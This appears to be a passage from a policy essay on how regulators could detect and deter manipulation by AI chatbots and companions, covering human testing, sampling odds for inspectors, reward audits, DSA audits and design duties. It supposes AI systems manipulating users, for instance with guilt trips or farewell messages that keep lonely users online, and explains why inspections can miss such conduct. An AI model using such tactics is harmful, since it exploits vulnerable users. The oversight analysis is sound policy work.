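Regulators could require companies to test systems on people before release. Akbulut and colleagues developed their experiments partly for this purpose, and some of their results first appeared in documents that Google published with Gemini 3. Such tests can compare versions of a system before anyone has become dependent on it. But researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm, so they can't directly test for the significant harm that the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires. A test lasting a few conversations also can't reproduce the effects of using an AI companion for a year.

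Tests can also miss a system that manipulates only a few people. If a chatbot manipulates 2% of its users, an inspector who reads 30 random conversations has a 55% chance of seeing no manipulation. She would need to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and she would then have to recognise it.

Belli objects that companies mostly test their own systems. Under the AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, they largely choose the test method and decide what counts as harmful behaviour. He contrasts this with EU food law, which defines "safe" and lets national authorities take their own samples. The comparison supports independent testing, but undue influence in a conversation is harder to measure than bacteria in milk.

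Auditors could examine what a system's training rewards instead of testing people. This might reveal a problem before it affects anyone, and the company could fix it by changing the reward. However, an incentive to influence people doesn't prove that the system acts on it. Even if the stated objective is harmless, a language model may learn manipulative tactics from its training data, such as guilt trips from novels. Auditors would therefore need access to the whole training process and the finished model. Twitter published parts of its ranking code but not the model's learned weights, which Carroll and colleagues consider the most important part for this kind of audit.

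The DSA already requires the largest services to assess their risks and pay for an independent audit every year. The resulting documents are so long and hard to understand that Tech Policy Press built an AI tool to search them, which Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

Company documents can provide evidence of intent that experiments can't. If a manager reads that a farewell message keeps lonely users online and then orders more messages like it, a court doesn't need to guess their purpose. But a company that fears being sued may stop studying its products' effects or stop recording what it finds, and the companies that investigate most carefully would then be the easiest to sue. Requiring every company to run certain tests and keep the results would reduce the legal advantage of not investigating. But it wouldn't produce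 a document showing that anyone intended a tactic the system learned by itself.

Finally, lawmakers can impose duties that apply whether or not anyone can prove harm. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EU's data protection authorities, say that platforms should present feeds with and without profiling equally and shouldn't nudge users towards the profiled one. An inspector can check both on screen in a few minutes. The guidelines also say that a platform should stop collecting data to profile someone who has chosen the feed without profiling, but an inspector can't check this without access to the company's systems.

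The usual objection to such duties is that they also restrict harmless designs. A firm might have to remove a feature that most people like because it could mislead a few. This problem is small for a duty to disclose a payment and larger for a limit on how warm an AI companion may sound.

A company can also fulfill a duty without making anyone better off. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers as part of a multi-billion-dollar settlement. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether these measures work. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram may open another app, and Meta's records alone wouldn't show that.
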